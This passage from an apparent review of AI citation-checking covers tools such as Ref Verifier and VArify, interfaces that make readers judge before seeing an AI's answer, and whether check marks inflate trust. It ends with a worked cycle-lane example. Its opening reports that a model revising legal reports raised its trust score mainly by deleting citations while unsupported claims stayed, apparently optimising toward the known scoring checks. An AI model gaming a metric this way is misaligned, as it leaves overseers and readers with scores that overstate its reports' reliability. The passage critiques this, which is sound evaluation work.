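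Much of the improvement came from deleting citations. The number of court cases cited fell from 146 to 104 with the existence results and to 74 with the full results. The reports also provided less legal evidence for their arguments. Deleting citations can raise the trust score because the score averages only the citations that remain. If three citations score 1, 1 and 0.25, deleting the last one raises the average from 0.75 to 1, even if the unsupported claim stays in the report.

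Deletion doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the two revised versions cited almost the same number of laws (751 and 748), yet the version based on all three checks described them more faithfully. However, the same checks provided both the feedback and the final score, so the model was revising towards a known marking scheme. Independent experts would need to grade the revised reports to show how much they improved.

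Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since checking all 72 reports took about two hours and cost roughly 10 yuan. Access to sources is a bigger problem. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks citations in scientific manuscripts. The tool could retrieve the full text for only 57.6% of 992 references, and for only 35% of those in biomedicine. Sometimes it could read only the first pages of a paywalled paper and reported that the source didn't support the claim, rather than that it couldn't read the rest.

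On eight manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched one person's judgement 71% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the tool's verdict was "partially supported" and the person's was "supported".

Eleven experienced reviewers tried the tool and rated its usefulness at a median of 6 out of 7. They strongly agreed that they would recheck a "not supported" verdict (median 7), but were less willing to accept a "supported" verdict without review. The paper reports two different medians for that second question, 5 and 3. These are stated intentions from a small group, and busy readers may act differently. If they recheck only the "not supported" verdicts, they will miss the unsupported claims that the tool wrongly approved.

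### Asking readers to judge first

Another approach, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to make readers form a judgement before they can accept the AI's answer. The interface might delay the answer, ask for the reader's own answer first or require them to look at the evidence.

*VArify*, the system for questions about food science, shows a summary of the evidence before the answer. In a study of six researchers, some inspected the evidence before seeing the answer and traced discrepancies to how the system had interpreted their question. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether this order led to better judgements.

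Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Bo, Wan and Anderson, whose highlighting experiment appears above. Withholding the AI's direct answer reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their reliance overall. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could also be effective, so readers may ignore general warnings less than critics fear.

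At 33 seconds a claim, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, judging 60 claims in a long report from short passages would take about 33 minutes. Judging only the five claims a decision depends on would take less than three. Real reports would probably take longer because their sources are harder to read than news articles. It therefore makes more sense to require a judgement on a few important claims than on every sentence, especially since readers who find it tedious may click through without thinking.

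### Does checking become another sign of authority?

A display full of passages and check marks could make a report look more reliable even if nobody reads them. The AI explanations had a similar effect. People who saw them rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article, though they trusted the explanations no more than the other group trusted the article. *VArify* cites an earlier study that found even experts could trust wrong AI answers too much when they came with a helpful-looking visualization.

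But this isn't true of every display. PaperTrail lowered trust, the four source displays left it about the same, and people shown retrieved paragraphs accepted fewer answers than people shown the full article. The worry seems most justified for displays that mark an answer as right. Showing the source text or pointing out gaps gives readers something to question.

A check mark from an accurate program would justify some extra trust in a claim, but readers might trust it too much. Suppose that 15 of a report's 60 claims are unsupported, and that the program approves 43 of the 45 supported claims and 4 of the 15 unsupported ones. A claim with a check mark then has a 91% chance of being supported (43 of 47), up from 75%. A reader who treats the marks as proof would accept 4 unsupported claims.

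Researchers could test this worry by giving people the same long report with real check marks, randomly placed check marks, or no check marks. If random marks raised trust as much as real ones, people would be responding to the appearance of checking.

### One paragraph with the evidence beside it

Consider an invented paragraph based on the cycle-lane example: "The city has 240 kilometres of protected cycle lane. The new lane on Station Road raised sales in nearby shops by 12%, and accidents there fell by a third." With the features described above, the reader might see this:

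| Claim | Evidence beside it | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The city has 240 kilometres of protected lane | A news article gives 240 kilometres, but the city's road survey gives 90 | Sources disagree |
| Sales rose by 12% | The cited evaluation contains no sales figures | No support found |
| Accidents fell by a third | The evaluation records 12 accidents in the year before the lane opened and 8 in the year after, and warns that these numbers are too small to show a trend | Supported, but the report omits the warning |

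The disagreement would come first because it most needs the reader's attention. If the decision depended on safety, the interface could hide the result for the third claim until the reader had read the passage and made a judgement.

An automatic revision might then produce this: "The city has 90 kilometres of protected cycle lane. Accidents on Station Road fell from 12 to 8 in the year after the new lane opened, but these numbers are too small to show a trend." The revision should include a note that the agent removed the sales claim because it found no evidence for it. Otherwise, someone interested in the effect on shops wouldn't know that the question was still open.

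The first correction depends on the agent finding the road survey. Without it, the table would show only a news article that agrees with the claim, and the reader would have no reason to doubt the figure. *VArify* similarly found that people couldn't verify information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.
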